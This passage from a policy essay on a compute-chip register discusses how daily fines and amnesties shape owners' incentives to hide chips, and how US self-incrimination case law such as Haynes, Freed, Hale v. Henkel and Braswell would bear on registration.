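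Daily fines create another difficulty because the total starts small. Suppose the fine is $411,000 a day, which adds up to $150 million after a year. If the authorities are equally likely to discover the chips on any day of the first year, the average fine on discovery is about $75 million. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected fine is $7.5 million, half of what the owner gains by hiding the chips that year. In the second year the average fine is about $225 million, and hiding no longer pays. An owner who expects an amnesty after twelve months can therefore profit from the first year and then register without penalty.

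A chip register could reasonably have one amnesty when it opens, since many companies will have old chips with incomplete paperwork. After that, a permanent low fee for late registration would be better than further amnesties, because owners would gain nothing by waiting.

### The right not to incriminate oneself

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from having to give evidence against themselves in criminal cases. This can conflict with a duty to register illegal possessions. *Haynes v. United States* (1968) concerned a man convicted of possessing an unregistered sawn-off shotgun. The law at the time required registration mainly from people who had obtained such weapons illegally, so registering the gun would have given the government evidence of a crime. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction and ruled that properly claiming this protection was a full defence.

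Congress changed the law later that year. The maker, importer or seller now had to register the weapon, so a person who held one illegally no longer had to report it. The government also could not use information a person filed as evidence against them for a crime committed before or at the time of filing. The Court upheld the amended law in *United States v. Freed* (1971), a case about hand grenades.

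A chip register could copy both changes. Sellers would report each transfer, and prosecutors could not use a person's registration to prove that the person had smuggled the chips before registering them. Prosecutors could still use the registration in cases about later crimes. For example, if someone registered 16 smuggled chips in January and used them for an attack in July, prosecutors could use the registration in a case about the attack.

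Companies in the United States do not have this privilege. In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), the Supreme Court decided that a corporation cannot refuse to hand over its records because they would incriminate it. The Court reasoned that the state creates corporations and gives them legal advantages, so it can inspect their books to see whether they have obeyed the law. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Court went further and required a man to produce the records of two companies he owned and ran, even though they might incriminate him personally. Nearly all large holders of AI chips are companies, so *Haynes* would not protect them, though it might protect a sole trader who bought 16 chips in his own name.

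The rule differs in EU competition cases, for example, where a company can refuse to answer questions that would force it to admit a breach but must still hand over existing documents.

Even in the United States, a company's managers and staff keep the privilege against self-incrimination for their own testimony. Investigators could make the company produce its list of chips and the emails of the person who approved a test, but that person could refuse to explain the decision if the answer might incriminate them.
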